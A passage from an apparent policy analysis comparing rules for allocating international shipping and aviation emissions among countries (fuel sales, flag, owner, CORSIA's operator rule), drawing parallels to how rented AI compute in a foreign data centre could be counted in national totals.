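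### Arguments for and against leaving emissions unallocated

One practical argument for option 1 is that governments can regulate ships and aircraft without first agreeing on an allocation rule. They can also apply the same rule everywhere, which matters because shipowners can avoid national rules. If one country taxes marine fuel, ships can refuel in another, and if it sets strict standards for ships on its register, owners can register them elsewhere. Owners have less to gain from doing either when the same rule applies to every ship.

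Shipowners make a similar argument. After the December 2026 session, their trade body, the International Chamber of Shipping, called for a single set of global rules to replace unilateral carbon prices, as Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports. It does not want ships to pay several times for the same emissions. ICAO's members took much the same position in 2025, when their Assembly reaffirmed CORSIA as the only global market-based measure for international aviation and called on members to express concern about duplicate schemes, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026). But replacing a stricter regional rule with a weak global one could leave emissions higher than they would otherwise have been.

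The main argument against option 1 is how long it has taken. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, and airlines must settle their first CORSIA obligations thirty years later. No global price on shipping emissions can apply before 2030, the year by which the IMO's strategy calls for annual shipping emissions to be at least 20% below their 2008 level.

Meanwhile, the carbon intensity of international shipping, measured against the fleet's carrying capacity, fell 33.1% between 2008 and 2025, according to IMO figures reported by Gao. It is hard to know how much of this fall to credit to IMO's efficiency rules, because shipowners also had reason to cut their fuel costs. The UNFCCC secretariat noted in 1996 that sailing 25% faster can double fuel consumption, so slowing down can save a lot of money. Biofuel use is a better test of the rules' effect, since owners have less commercial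 reason to buy biofuels. Their share of reported marine fuel more than doubled in 2025, but only to 1.2%.

This record doesn't show that allocation would have worked better. The governments that blocked a carbon price at the IMO might equally have refused to accept bunker emissions in their national targets, or accepted them and then missed the targets. But allocation would have rewarded governments that were willing to act. Under option 1, a country's national total is the same whether or not it persuades its airlines to burn less fuel on international routes.

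Governments at IMO did not have to divide shipping emissions among themselves, but their national interests still led them to disagree about whether ships should pay, how much, and who should receive the money.

### Foreign tenants' computing power outside national totals

Under option 1, host country H in the worked example would report two figures. Its national total would be the 30 million chip-hours used by the company from H, and a separate entry would show the 50 million used by the tenant from T. T, the operator's country O, and U, where some of the end users are, would report none of the 50 million. Only 30 million of the data centre's 80 million chip-hours would appear in any country's total.

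Collecting the figures would be fairly easy. The operator knows how many chip-hours it has sold and to whom, and H needs only the customer's country, not the end users' locations, to put them in the right entry. A grid planner in H could add the two entries to get the whole load.

The totals would be much less useful for limiting compute, because companies could move work out of them. Suppose H had agreed to a cap on its national total. The company from H could rent its 30 million chip-hours through a subsidiary in T, and H's total would fall to zero while the same chips did the same work. If H treated the subsidiary's rentals as the parent company's, the company could rent chips in T instead. A company from T could likewise rent chips in H, and both countries' totals would fall. Airlines cannot do this with domestic flights, since a flight between two Dutch airports cannot take place anywhere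 else, but much computing work can run in any country with the right chips and a good connection.

If no country were responsible for the 50 million chip-hours, any control would have to apply directly to companies, as CORSIA's requirements apply to airlines. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a rule of this kind. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. This puts the model in a category with extra duties for its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and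 the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

The second tenant's training run would probably exceed the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A chip rated at 15,800 TPP can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Running at full speed for 30 million chip-hours, such chips would perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Real training runs are slower, but even at 40% of full speed the total would be about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, four times the threshold. The run would stay below the threshold only if the chips averaged less than about 9% of their top speed.

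If the tenant offered the model in the EU, the duties would apply to it wherever T and H were. Nobody would need to decide whether the chip-hours were domestic or international, or which country they belonged to. The US rule of November 2026 also applies to companies, but it depends on the nationality of a data centre's customers.

The AI Act would cover only part of the 50 million chip-hours. Its threshold applies to computing power used for training, so the 20 million used to answer queries would not count. The threshold also applies to each model separately, so any number of companies could each train several models just below it without triggering the presumption. The Net-Zero Framework has a similar gap, since every ship could meet its fuel-intensity limit while a growing fleet emitted more in total. CORSIA's baseline does apply to total emissions, but ICAO can calculate that total only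 because nearly every government reports its airlines' emissions.

The EU can apply its threshold to foreign companies because they want to sell in its market. A provider that stayed out of that market could ignore the rule, and other governments could set a different threshold or none. International computing has no equivalent of ICAO or IMO through which governments could agree on a common threshold.

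## Allocation to the country where the fuel is sold

Option 3 would move bunker emissions out of the separate entry and into the national total of the country that sold the fuel. Governments already treat road fuel this way.

The rule's main strength is that it uses existing data on fuel sales, so nobody has to trace a ship's owner, route or cargo. In 1994 the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's secretariat pointed out that governments were already sending this data to bodies such as the UN Statistical Office, so the rule would be technically straightforward.

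The data have some faults. In June 1996 the UNFCCC secretariat published the bunker emissions that governments had reported for 1990, along with its own estimates for 1992 from International Energy Agency delivery data. The two Dutch figures were within 4% (40.6 and 39.0 Mt), but the Swiss estimate was about 50% higher than the reported figure (3.2 against 2.2 Mt). Some of that difference may be real, because the figures are for different years. The agency's data were also national totals, which don't show who bought the fuel. Only Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had figures for individual companies and suppliers, and only for Europe.

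The parallel with road fuel has limits too. The secretariat noted that road transport differs in the number of vehicles and in how people make decisions. Most drivers fill up near where they drive, so a country's sales of road fuel roughly match the driving done there, but a shipping company can choose between ports on different continents.

### Countries that sell to passing traffic

Option 3 would have raised the Dutch national total for 1990 from about 174 to about 215 Mt of CO2, an increase of 23%, mostly because of fuel for ships. The US total would have risen by less than 2%.

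The Dutch total would also have become less stable. *International marine and aviation bunker fuel* (1999), an analysis of International Energy Agency statistics, found that a country's use of marine bunker fuel sometimes changed by more than 50% in a year. A change of that size in Dutch marine sales would have been about 18 Mt. The Dutch projections that the UNFCCC secretariat collected showed domestic emissions falling by 6.4 Mt over the 1990s, so one year's change in fuel sales could have outweighed a decade of domestic reductions.

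A few countries sell most of the fuel. According to the 1999 analysis, the ten largest accounted for about two-thirds of the world total, for ships and for aircraft alike. The UNFCCC secretariat's figures for 1993 include these shares of world marine bunker supplies:

| Country | Share of fuel oil (%) | Share of gas oil (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| Netherlands | 12.3 | 9.8 |
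| Singapore | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| Japan | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6.4 | 20.3 |
| Belgium | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| South Korea | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| United Kingdom | 1.6 | 6.0 |

Ships burned about 100 Mt of fuel oil in 1990 and 40 Mt of gas oil, so fuel oil matters more. Gibraltar, a territory of a few square kilometres, sold 1.0% of the world's marine fuel oil, the same share as Brazil.

Singapore is now a more extreme case than the Netherlands. Its port authority recorded sales of about 55 Mt of marine fuel in 2024. Burning that fuel releases roughly 170 Mt of CO2, about three times the greenhouse gas emissions in Singapore's own inventory for 2022 (just under 60 Mt). If Singapore had to count the fuel, eliminating all its domestic emissions would reduce its total by only about a quarter.

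Airports also sell fuel to passing traffic. In 1993 airlines took on 1.96 Mt of fuel in Thailand, nearly twice the 1.08 Mt that airlines registered in Thailand took on worldwide.

It is hard to call the sellers the polluters in these cases. They earn money from the fuel, but the shipping company or airline decides how much to burn, and the cargo or passengers may have no connection with the country where the ship or aircraft refuelled.

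### Tankering

A country that has to count the emissions from fuel it sells can lower its total by selling less, even if ships and aircraft burn as much as before. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's secretariat pointed out in 1994 that ships have large tanks, so if only Annex I Parties had targets, ships could fill up in other countries with no overall reduction in emissions.

Aircraft have less room for extra fuel, and carrying it makes them burn more. But on short routes an airline can save money by tankering, which means taking on more fuel than the next leg needs because fuel costs more at the next stop. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated the effects in 2019. According to *Fuel Tankering* (Tabernier, Fernández and colleagues, 2021), the estimate used European traffic from June 2018 and the prices that two airlines had negotiated at 140 airports. From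 these, Eurocontrol calculated where tankering was possible and would save at least €30 per flight after paying for the extra fuel and carbon allowances.

Tankering was profitable on about 21% of flights within Europe, according to *Fuel tankering in relation to a Dutch CO2 ceiling for aviation* (Peeters, Uitbeijerse and colleagues, 2021). Scaled up to a year, the net savings for airlines came to €265 million and the extra fuel burned came to 286,000 tonnes, which released about 0.9 Mt of CO2. These figures come from a model of what would be profitable, not from fuel records, although pilots and dispatchers told Eurocontrol that the practice was common. *Tankering in aviation* (Transport & Environment, 2022) finds that tankering would be profitable on 37% of flights within Europe.

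A carbon price does little to stop tankering. Eurocontrol's model assumed €20 per tonne of CO2. Based on the study's totals, the price would have to exceed €300 to cancel the whole saving, though tankering would become unprofitable on many individual flights at much lower prices.

The extra 0.9 Mt is only about 0.5% of emissions from flights leaving European airports. The bigger problem with option 3 is that it assigns all the tankered fuel, not just the extra fuel burned to carry it, to the wrong country.

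Peeters and colleagues examined how this could affect a national target. The Dutch government was considering a ceiling on CO2 from flights leaving the Netherlands, and fuel sales were one way to measure those emissions. The proposed ceiling for 2030 was 10.9 Mt, the 2005 level. Projected emissions were 14.3 Mt, so airlines would have had to cut 3.4 Mt.

Fuel was cheap at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport (in June 2018 it cost 55% more at Bastia, in Corsica), so aircraft probably left with more than they needed. Peeters and colleagues put this surplus at 1% to 5% of sales. By no longer buying it, airlines could have achieved 4% to 21% of the required cut with little change in what their aircraft burned.

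The estimate of the surplus is rough. Dutch fuel sales implied emissions about 9% higher, on average, than models of the actual flights did. But a similar gap appeared for all departures from Europe, where tankering between European airports should largely cancel out, so much of the Dutch gap is probably due to the models.

Airlines could also have brought fuel in from abroad. Peeters and colleagues assumed that narrow-body aircraft could arrive with spare fuel for 500 km of the return flight, and wide-body aircraft with enough for 1,500 km. That would cover about a quarter of the fuel for flights leaving the Netherlands, or 3.6 Mt of CO2, which is more than the whole cut. Fuel consumption would rise by about 1%. The Netherlands could have reported meeting its target while the flights emitted slightly more than before.

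This is a technical limit, and how close airlines came to it would depend on prices. In one example from Peeters and colleagues, tankering on a 5,300 km flight saves about $620 at the low oil prices of 2015 but loses about $1,820 at the high prices of 2011. The price gap between the airports is the same in both years, but more expensive oil raises the cost of carrying the extra weight.

### Rules against tankering and the UK's carbon budgets

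Since January 2025, the European Union has restricted tankering by requiring airlines to load at each EU airport at least 90% of the fuel they need for flights from it. The rule accompanies a requirement that suppliers blend in sustainable aviation fuel, which costs more than ordinary jet fuel. The ICCT (2021), a research group on clean transport, had examined the risk that airlines would avoid the blend by filling up outside the EU.

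EASA's *ReFuelEU Aviation Annual Technical Report* (2025) contains figures for 2024, the year before the 90% rule took effect, so it provides a useful baseline but doesn't show whether the rule works. Airlines were above 90% for the EU as a whole, but at individual airports, where governments enforce the rule, they were above it in only 87 of 143 cases.

Airlines will probably have more reason to tanker as the required share of sustainable fuel rises. At EASA's 2024 reference prices, sustainable fuel made from waste oils cost €2,085 per tonne and ordinary jet fuel €734. The 2% blend required in 2025 would add about €27 to the price of a tonne, or less than 4%. The 20% required from 2035 would add about €270, or 37%, if prices stayed the same.

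Under the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008, five-year carbon budgets exclude emissions from international aviation and shipping unless ministers make regulations to include them. In April 2021 the government announced that the sixth budget, for 2033 to 2037, would include the UK's share of these emissions, though the announcement alone did not change which emissions count under the Act. UK inventories estimate that share largely from fuel sales, so including it would be close to option 3.

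The UK can adopt such a rule more easily than the Netherlands could. In 1990 the UK's bunker emissions were 20.7 Mt, or 3.5% of its domestic CO2 emissions. A country that adopts the rule alone also avoids the argument over how much other countries should count, but it still risks ships and aircraft refuelling elsewhere.

### Counting compute in the host country

For rented compute, the host country is the nearest match to the country of sale, because the tenant's work uses electricity and chips there. In the worked example, H would count its 30 million domestic chip-hours plus the 50 million that T's tenant rents, for a total of 80 million. O, T and U would count nothing from this data centre.

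H could get the figure from the operator and check it against the building's electricity use. H would not need the customers' names, so it wouldn't matter if the tenant from T rented through a reseller or a subsidiary. The total would also be less prone to sharp rises than a port's fuel sales. The 10,000 chips can provide at most 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so H's total could rise by at most about 10% without more chips.

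H would have the same complaint as the Netherlands, but a stronger one, because five-eighths of its total would come from work for a foreign company, whereas bunker fuel would have made up about a fifth of the enlarged Dutch total.

H would, however, have more control over the data centre than a port has over a ship. It could inspect the building, tax it, limit its electricity or refuse permission to expand it. But if H used these powers to stay under a cap, the tenant could rent chips in another country. This resembles tankering, except that H's total would fall only if the chips in H did less work. An airline that brings its own fuel to Schiphol still flies out of Schiphol, so Dutch fuel sales fall while Dutch air traffic stays the same. If the tenant moved to another country in the agreement, that country's total would rise by the same amount that H's fell. If it moved to a country outside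 the agreement, the work would no longer be counted.

Most of the world's AI compute would count in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI dataset, which counted clusters of chips, put the May 2025 shares at about three-quarters for the United States and 15% for China. Pilz and colleagues found the same shares for March 2025, in data covering only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

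These figures come from different methods, so they don't show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound, since outsiders can verify only some of the country's systems. Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this discrepancy consistent with smuggling, and its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. China's share could therefore be wrong by several percentage points, though the estimates of the American share are fairly consistent.

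As with bunker fuel, a country's share of the world total is a poor guide to how heavily the rule would weigh on it. The United States is home to many of the companies that use its data centres. A small country with many foreign-owned data centres is more like Singapore. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centres could take nearly half of Ireland's electricity generation by 2030. The exact figure is uncertain because the method relies partly on language models to infer from company reports and news where firms will build. Still, if Ireland had a compute cap based on its own companies' needs, counting computing power by host country could put it far over the limit.

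For compute, option 3 coincides with option 8, the national-space rule, because a chip does its work in the same place where it draws its power. Ships buy fuel in port and burn much of it on the high seas, so for them the two rules give very different results. Counting by host country would cover nearly all rented compute. (A data centre on a ship in international waters, or in orbit, would need a rule of its own.)

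### The country that sells the chips

Option 3 could also mean allocation to the country that sells the chips, since operators buy chips, like fuel, to provide a service. This count would be easy to start because, according to Epoch AI, four American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and Huawei account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

This option would barely divide emissions among countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. On that estimate, the United States would count more than 96% of the five companies' output, wherever the chips went. In the worked example, if the 10,000 chips came from Nvidia, H, O, T and U would count nothing unless one of them was the United States.

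It is also unclear who the seller is. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but a company in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and other firms build them into servers elsewhere. Google and Amazon install many of their chips in their own data centres, so there may be no sale to record.

The more basic reason the comparison with fuel fails is that a chip can run for years after its sale. A ship burns a tonne of fuel once, so fuel sales are a good measure of emissions. If an operator bought 10,000 chips in one year and none in the next, sales would fall to zero in the second year while the chips still provided 80 million chip-hours. Their owner could also resell them or ship them to another country.

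Chip sales are more useful for control than for accounting. A government can require a licence from a few exporters more easily than it can monitor every data centre abroad. The US AI Diffusion Rule controlled chips through their sellers but counted them against the country of destination.

### Traded electricity as a precedent

Traded electricity is a closer precedent for rented computing power than road fuel is, since the machinery stays in one country. Under the IPCC's inventory guidelines, the country that generates the electricity counts the emissions, even if it exports the power. The UNFCCC secretariat called this the "generator option" and saw it as advantageous because governments already had the data and didn't need to negotiate with their neighbours over each other's figures. But the importing country isn't responsible for the emissions from the electricity it uses, and an exporter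 that burns fossil fuel has more difficulty meeting its own emissions target.

The burden depends on how the exporter generates its power. In 1993 France exported 65.1 terawatt-hours and imported only 4.0. Its exports came mostly from nuclear plants, so counting them would have added little to France's emissions. Denmark, which relied heavily on coal, would have had to count much higher emissions for each unit it sold abroad. Compute has no equivalent of French nuclear power, because every chip-hour rented to a foreign tenant adds one chip-hour to H's total. H can't avoid that increase without giving up the business.

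Under the secretariat's other rule, the importing country does the counting, so H would subtract 50 million chip-hours and T would add them. The secretariat listed questions that countries would have to settle first, and most also apply to computing. Countries trading electricity would have to choose between figures for the actual power station and an average across all stations, just as H and T would have to choose between the tenant's actual chips and an average for the data centre. One country has to count the electricity lost in transmission, and H or T might have to count the 7.6 million chip-hours when the chips in H are idle. Trade among three or more countries complicates the accounts for electricity, as resellers would for compute.

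In early climate reports, countries chose different methods of accounting for traded electricity. According to the UNFCCC secretariat, Denmark adjusted its 1990 figure as if its own plants had generated the power it imported. The Netherlands included imported electricity in its projection for 2000 but attached no emissions to it, and Switzerland left emissions from traded electricity out of its projections. The secretariat warned that such differences could lead two countries to count the same emissions, or neither to count them.

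The generator option already applies to the electricity that data centres use. If power stations in H supply the 10,000 chips, the CO2 from those stations counts in H's national total, including the part emitted to run chips for the tenant from T. Counting chip-hours by host country would put the computing in the same national account as the emissions from powering it.

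## Allocation by the operator's nationality or the place of registration

Option 4 assigns emissions to the carrier's country, wherever the ship or aircraft travels or refuels. This avoids the main weakness of counting fuel sales. If a Dutch airline fills up in London instead of Amsterdam, the emissions still count toward the Dutch total, so tankering can't lower it.

The difficulty is deciding which country is the carrier's, because option 4 contains three rules. Suppose a tanker belongs to a Greek company, flies the Liberian flag and is run by a management firm in Cyprus. The company rule would assign its emissions to Greece, the register rule to Liberia and the operator rule to Cyprus. (For ships, the UNFCCC secretariat took the transporting company's nationality to be the country where the shipowner is based.)

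### Flags and owners

According to the UK government's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026), every merchant ship must be registered in a country, known as its flag state. Open registers accept ships from owners in any country. Critics call them "flags of convenience" because an owner can choose one for its low taxes or looser rules on hiring crew.

The secretariat's 1996 figures show how far flags and owners had separated. They give each country's share of the world cargo fleet, by carrying capacity:

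| Country | Share by flag, 1995 (%) | Share by ownership, 1992 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 15.0 | not listed |
| Liberia | 13.5 | not listed |
| Greece | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Cyprus | 5.6 | not listed |
| Bahamas | 5.0 | not listed |
| Norway | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| Japan | 3.9 | 13.3 |
| China | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| United States | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| United Kingdom | not listed | 3.5 |

Each list includes only nineteen countries, so a country marked "not listed" has a share of no more than 1.2% by flag or 1.0% by ownership. The three-year gap between the lists can't explain differences this large.

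If emissions had followed carrying capacity, Greece would have counted about 32 Mt of CO2 for 1990 under the register rule and 65 Mt under the company rule. (That is only a rough guide, since a fast container ship burns more fuel than a slow tanker of the same capacity.)

The choice also affected how much of the fleet would be assigned to Annex I Parties, which had the stronger obligations. Eleven of the nineteen largest shipowning countries were Annex I Parties, and together they owned 59.9% of world capacity. Only six of the nineteen largest registers belonged to Annex I Parties, with 20.6% of capacity. Even if every ship outside those nineteen registers had flown an Annex I flag, the share would have reached only about 41%, so allocation by register would have assigned most shipping emissions to countries with no target. More than a quarter of capacity was registered in places that were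 not then Parties to the convention at all, including Liberia and Cyprus.

Ship ownership and registration are still concentrated in different countries. At the start of 2026, Greece, China and Japan owned the largest fleets, while Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. World Ports' *UNCTAD* reports that a year earlier, those three registers held 46.5% of the world's carrying capacity, and owners from Greece, China and Japan held over 40%.

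The two rules would give more similar results for China than for the other big owners, because about two-thirds of Chinese-owned ships fly the Chinese flag, according to UNCTAD's *Handbook of Statistics 2023* (2023). Nearly half of Japanese-owned ships fly Panama's flag. Greek owners had 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 flew the Greek flag, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

### Airlines and their home countries

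Airlines are more closely tied to one country. The secretariat's fuel figures for 1993 compare what each country's airlines took on worldwide with what all airlines took on in that country. The first corresponds roughly to the company rule and the second to option 3, the country of sale. At 3.155 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of fuel, some of the results are:

| Country | Its own airlines, worldwide (Mt CO2) | All airlines refuelling there (Mt CO2) |
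|---|---|---|
| United States | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| United Kingdom | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| Japan | 12.8 | 16.7 |
| Germany | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Russia | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Netherlands | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Singapore | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| South Korea | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| New Zealand | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Thailand | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.9 | 4.4 |

In eight of the eighteen countries the secretariat listed, the two figures are within 10% of each other. An airline usually flies out of its home country and back, and foreign airlines do the same in reverse, so much of the difference cancels out. But Russia would have counted almost twice as much under the company rule as under option 3, and the United Arab Emirates less than a quarter as much.

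These figures are better for comparing the two rules than for measuring any country's emissions. ICAO calculated them from flight schedules and manufacturers' fuel data. They leave out charter, private and military flights, and may count some flights twice. The secretariat did not specify whether they include domestic flights. For Australia, which has long domestic routes, fuel taken on in the country corresponds to 5.2 Mt of CO2, close to the 4.7 Mt the secretariat estimated separately for international aviation in 1992. The figures therefore probably cover mainly international flights. But for the UK, the corresponding amounts are 22.2 and 12.0 Mt, a difference too large for one year's growth to explain.

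### Can the carrier's country control the emissions?

The best argument for option 4 is that a government can regulate its own companies wherever they operate. The UNFCCC secretariat thought the owner's or operator's country might be well placed to use standards, taxes or levies to make a company use less fuel worldwide.

For ships, the secretariat found this argument convincing only under the company rule. A flag state earns fees from the ships on its register but often has little direct responsibility for how they operate. The problem with the operator rule was that the operator was far removed from both the fuel data and the main responsibility for maintenance and finances.

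One objection to the company rule is that a company's nationality may mean little. In 1994 the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's secretariat noted that a carrier that looked national could be the local affiliate of a foreign group. UNCTAD had already reported that giving multinational companies a nationality was becoming less meaningful. The committee's secretariat also warned that if only Annex I Parties controlled their carriers, the business might move to carriers from other countries. For example, if the Netherlands taxed its own airlines' fuel on a route to New York, passengers could fly with an American airline instead.

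Ownership also doesn't show who benefits from the transport. Greek and Norwegian ships often work in cross trades, carrying cargo between other countries, and rarely visit home. Japan, the United States and the UK moved large quantities of goods on ships owned, registered or operated in other countries. The owner's country receives profits from the voyage, so allocating emissions to it isn't arbitrary, but the importer and exporter benefit too.

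The register rule is easier to apply but also easier to avoid. The committee's secretariat noted that owners choose registers largely for financial reasons, particularly in shipping, and can easily change them. If a flag state began discussing controls, it might struggle to find anyone with real responsibility for the ships, or the ships might move to another register.

More recent experience supports this objection. World Ports reports a surge in "flag-hopping", in which ships change registers repeatedly, as governments tightened sanctions and other rules. Some ships have no genuine registration at all, and UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* describes IMO work on registration guidelines, partly to deal with fraudulent registration. Large registers also grow and shrink noticeably within a year. According to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, by the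 shipping institute ISL, Panama's fleet lost 3.9% of its tonnage in 2025 while Liberia's gained 6.1%, although new and scrapped ships account for some of these changes.

Open registers can enforce some rules. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, rates flag states on nineteen criteria, including inspection records and whether they have ratified the main conventions. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each had at most one possible weakness. These results suggest that open registers can apply rules that every register shares, but provide little evidence about whether Liberia would limit its own fleet's emissions if Panama did not.

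Data are a smaller obstacle now than in the 1990s. The UNFCCC secretariat had suggested using the oil record book that the IMO's pollution convention already required ships to keep, but expected that many countries would need better systems. Since 2019, IMO rules have required ships of 5,000 gross tonnage and above to report their annual fuel use to the flag state or an organisation acting for it. The flag state checks the figures and sends them to an IMO database. A register rule could start from these reports, but a company rule would also need a reliable record of who owns each ship.

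### How CORSIA assigns an airline to a state

CORSIA, the airline offsetting scheme, already uses a version of option 4 to decide which state supervises each airline. ICAO's standards for the scheme, in Annex 16 to the Chicago Convention, assign each flight in two stages.

The first step is to identify the airline responsible for the flight. If the aircraft identification in the flight plan begins with an ICAO designator, a three-letter airline code such as KLM, the flight belongs to the airline with that code. If the flight plan gives the aircraft's registration mark instead, the flight belongs to the airline whose air operator certificate, the licence to carry passengers or cargo, lists the aircraft. If neither method identifies an airline, the aircraft's owner counts as the operator.

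The standards then assign the airline to a state:

1. If the airline has an ICAO designator, its state is the one that notified ICAO of the code.
2. If it has no designator but has an air operator certificate, its state is the one that issued the certificate.
3. If it has neither, its state is the one where the company is legally registered.

The airline's state approves its fuel monitoring plan, receives its verified emissions report, calculates how much the airline must offset and checks that the airline has cancelled enough units. If an airline changes its code, certificate or legal registration and moves to another state, the new state takes over these duties at the start of the next three-year compliance period.

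If a Brazilian airline leases an Irish-registered aircraft from an Irish company and flies it from São Paulo to Lisbon under its own code, CORSIA assigns the emissions to Brazil. The aircraft's owner, its place of registration and the passengers' nationalities make no difference. This is the operator rule, which the UNFCCC secretariat had thought least practical for ships.

Allocation by the operator's nationality works for airlines because each one needs an air operator certificate, and the authority that issues it already inspects the airline and can stop it flying. An airline also has more to lose than a shipowner by moving to another country, because agreements between governments decide which countries' airlines may fly international routes, often with conditions on who owns and controls the airlines.

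CORSIA also avoids some disputes over the nationality of large airline groups. KLM's parent, Air France–KLM, is a French company, but CORSIA assigns KLM to the Netherlands. A parent and a wholly owned subsidiary can report as a single airline only if both are registered in the same state and that state agrees. France and the Netherlands would have more reason to dispute this assignment if the emissions counted in national totals. Under CORSIA, governments supervise the airlines assigned to them, so a large airline adds administrative work but doesn't make a national target harder to meet. CORSIA's wide acceptance is therefore only limited evidence that governments would accept option 4 for national totals.

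All airlines on a covered route face the same rule, so passengers can't avoid the scheme by choosing a foreign airline, as they could with a national tax on one country's carriers.

### O or S for the 50 million chip-hours

In the worked example, an operator headquartered in O owns 10,000 chips in H through a subsidiary registered in S. O would count the 50 million chip-hours that the tenant from T rents under the company rule, and S would count them under the register rule. In both cases, H would still count its 30 million domestic chip-hours, and T and U would count nothing from this data centre.

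The operator rule would also assign the chip-hours to O, because the same company owns and runs the chips. But if that company hired a firm from H to run the data centre from day to day, H might have to count them. An agreement would need to specify whether the operator is the firm that maintains the machines or the one that decides who may rent them.

Chips are not registered to a country as ships are, so the closest equivalent to a ship's register is the company register in S. Changing the registration would be even easier than reflagging a ship, because the operator could transfer the chips to a subsidiary in another country without the tenant noticing any difference. To prevent this, countries could base the allocation on the ultimate parent company, which the US rule of November 2026 already looks to for tenants. The 50 million would then be allocated to O again.

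CORSIA's steps would not help much here because the data centre has no equivalent of an airline code or an air operator certificate. Only the last step, legal registration, would apply. If the subsidiary in S signed the contracts, this step would allocate the emissions to S, which may have as little connection with the data centre as Liberia has with a Greek-owned tanker registered there. A system closer to CORSIA would require each data centre operator to be licensed and supervised by one government.

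O would have real power over the operator. International law recognises that a state can claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*). The United States and China have laws that let them require their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. Earlier researchers proposed that governments could use operators to keep records of who rents compute, check AI companies' commitments and enforce rules. The operator in the example holds the contracts and can cut off the tenant.

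H could still make its own demands because the data centre is on its territory. Richardson and colleagues stress that several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same data centre, and that a claim doesn't guarantee control. Control also depends on each government's power to enforce its rules, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. For instance, O might order the operator to refuse a tenant while H's law required the operator to honour the tenant's contract.

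O would have the same complaint as Greece. It would count 50 million chip-hours that neither run in O nor serve anyone there, although O's company earns the rent. O could lower its total by making the operator sell the data centre to a firm from H, but the same chips would keep doing the same work for the same tenant. If O made the operator rent out less, the tenant could look for one from another country.

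### Who owns the world's AI chips

How easily a tenant could switch operators depends on how many others have chips to rent, and ownership is very concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. By comparison, the three largest shipowning countries together own a little over 40% of the world's merchant fleet.

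The 71% is close to Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, but the ownership figure covers five companies' chips anywhere in the world, while the location figure covers chips in the United States regardless of who owns them. Other American companies, such as CoreWeave, also own many chips, so the total American share by ownership must be above 71%.

Smuggling explains part of the difference between China's 5% share by ownership and its roughly 10% share by location, because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, adding them would raise the ownership share to about 7.5%. The two estimates also cover different periods, so they needn't agree exactly.

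Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that it assigns ownership informally, so a data centre partly owned by outside investors can count entirely as a technology company's. This works for studying who controls compute, but it would be too loose for an agreement that required countries to account for every chip. The estimates also measure chips by their rated peak speed, usually on 8-bit numbers, which may not reflect how much useful work they do.

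Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic 1.19 million, nearly all of them rented. Together that is roughly 15% of the world total implied by Google's share. The estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI's figure could be from about 1.25 to 2.19 million. But the two companies clearly control a lot of compute that ownership data assign to others.

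The choice between the operator's nationality and the tenant's may matter less for national accounts here, because both companies and their main suppliers are American and either method would assign the compute to the United States. The choice matters more when a Chinese company rents American-owned chips in a third country. Ownership data assign that compute to the United States, and Epoch AI's figure for China excludes it. A US official could not use the count to find out who is training models on those chips.

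### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues come closer to showing how the choice between location and operator would affect other countries. They searched 193 countries and collected public information on 775 data centre projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. The projects include existing and planned data centres, supercomputers and cloud services, with a total reported investment of $360 billion. For each project, they looked for the operator's nationality.

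American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these had 48% of the investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, they operated 27%, with 56% of the investment. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, with 5% of the investment, or 1% excluding projects in China.

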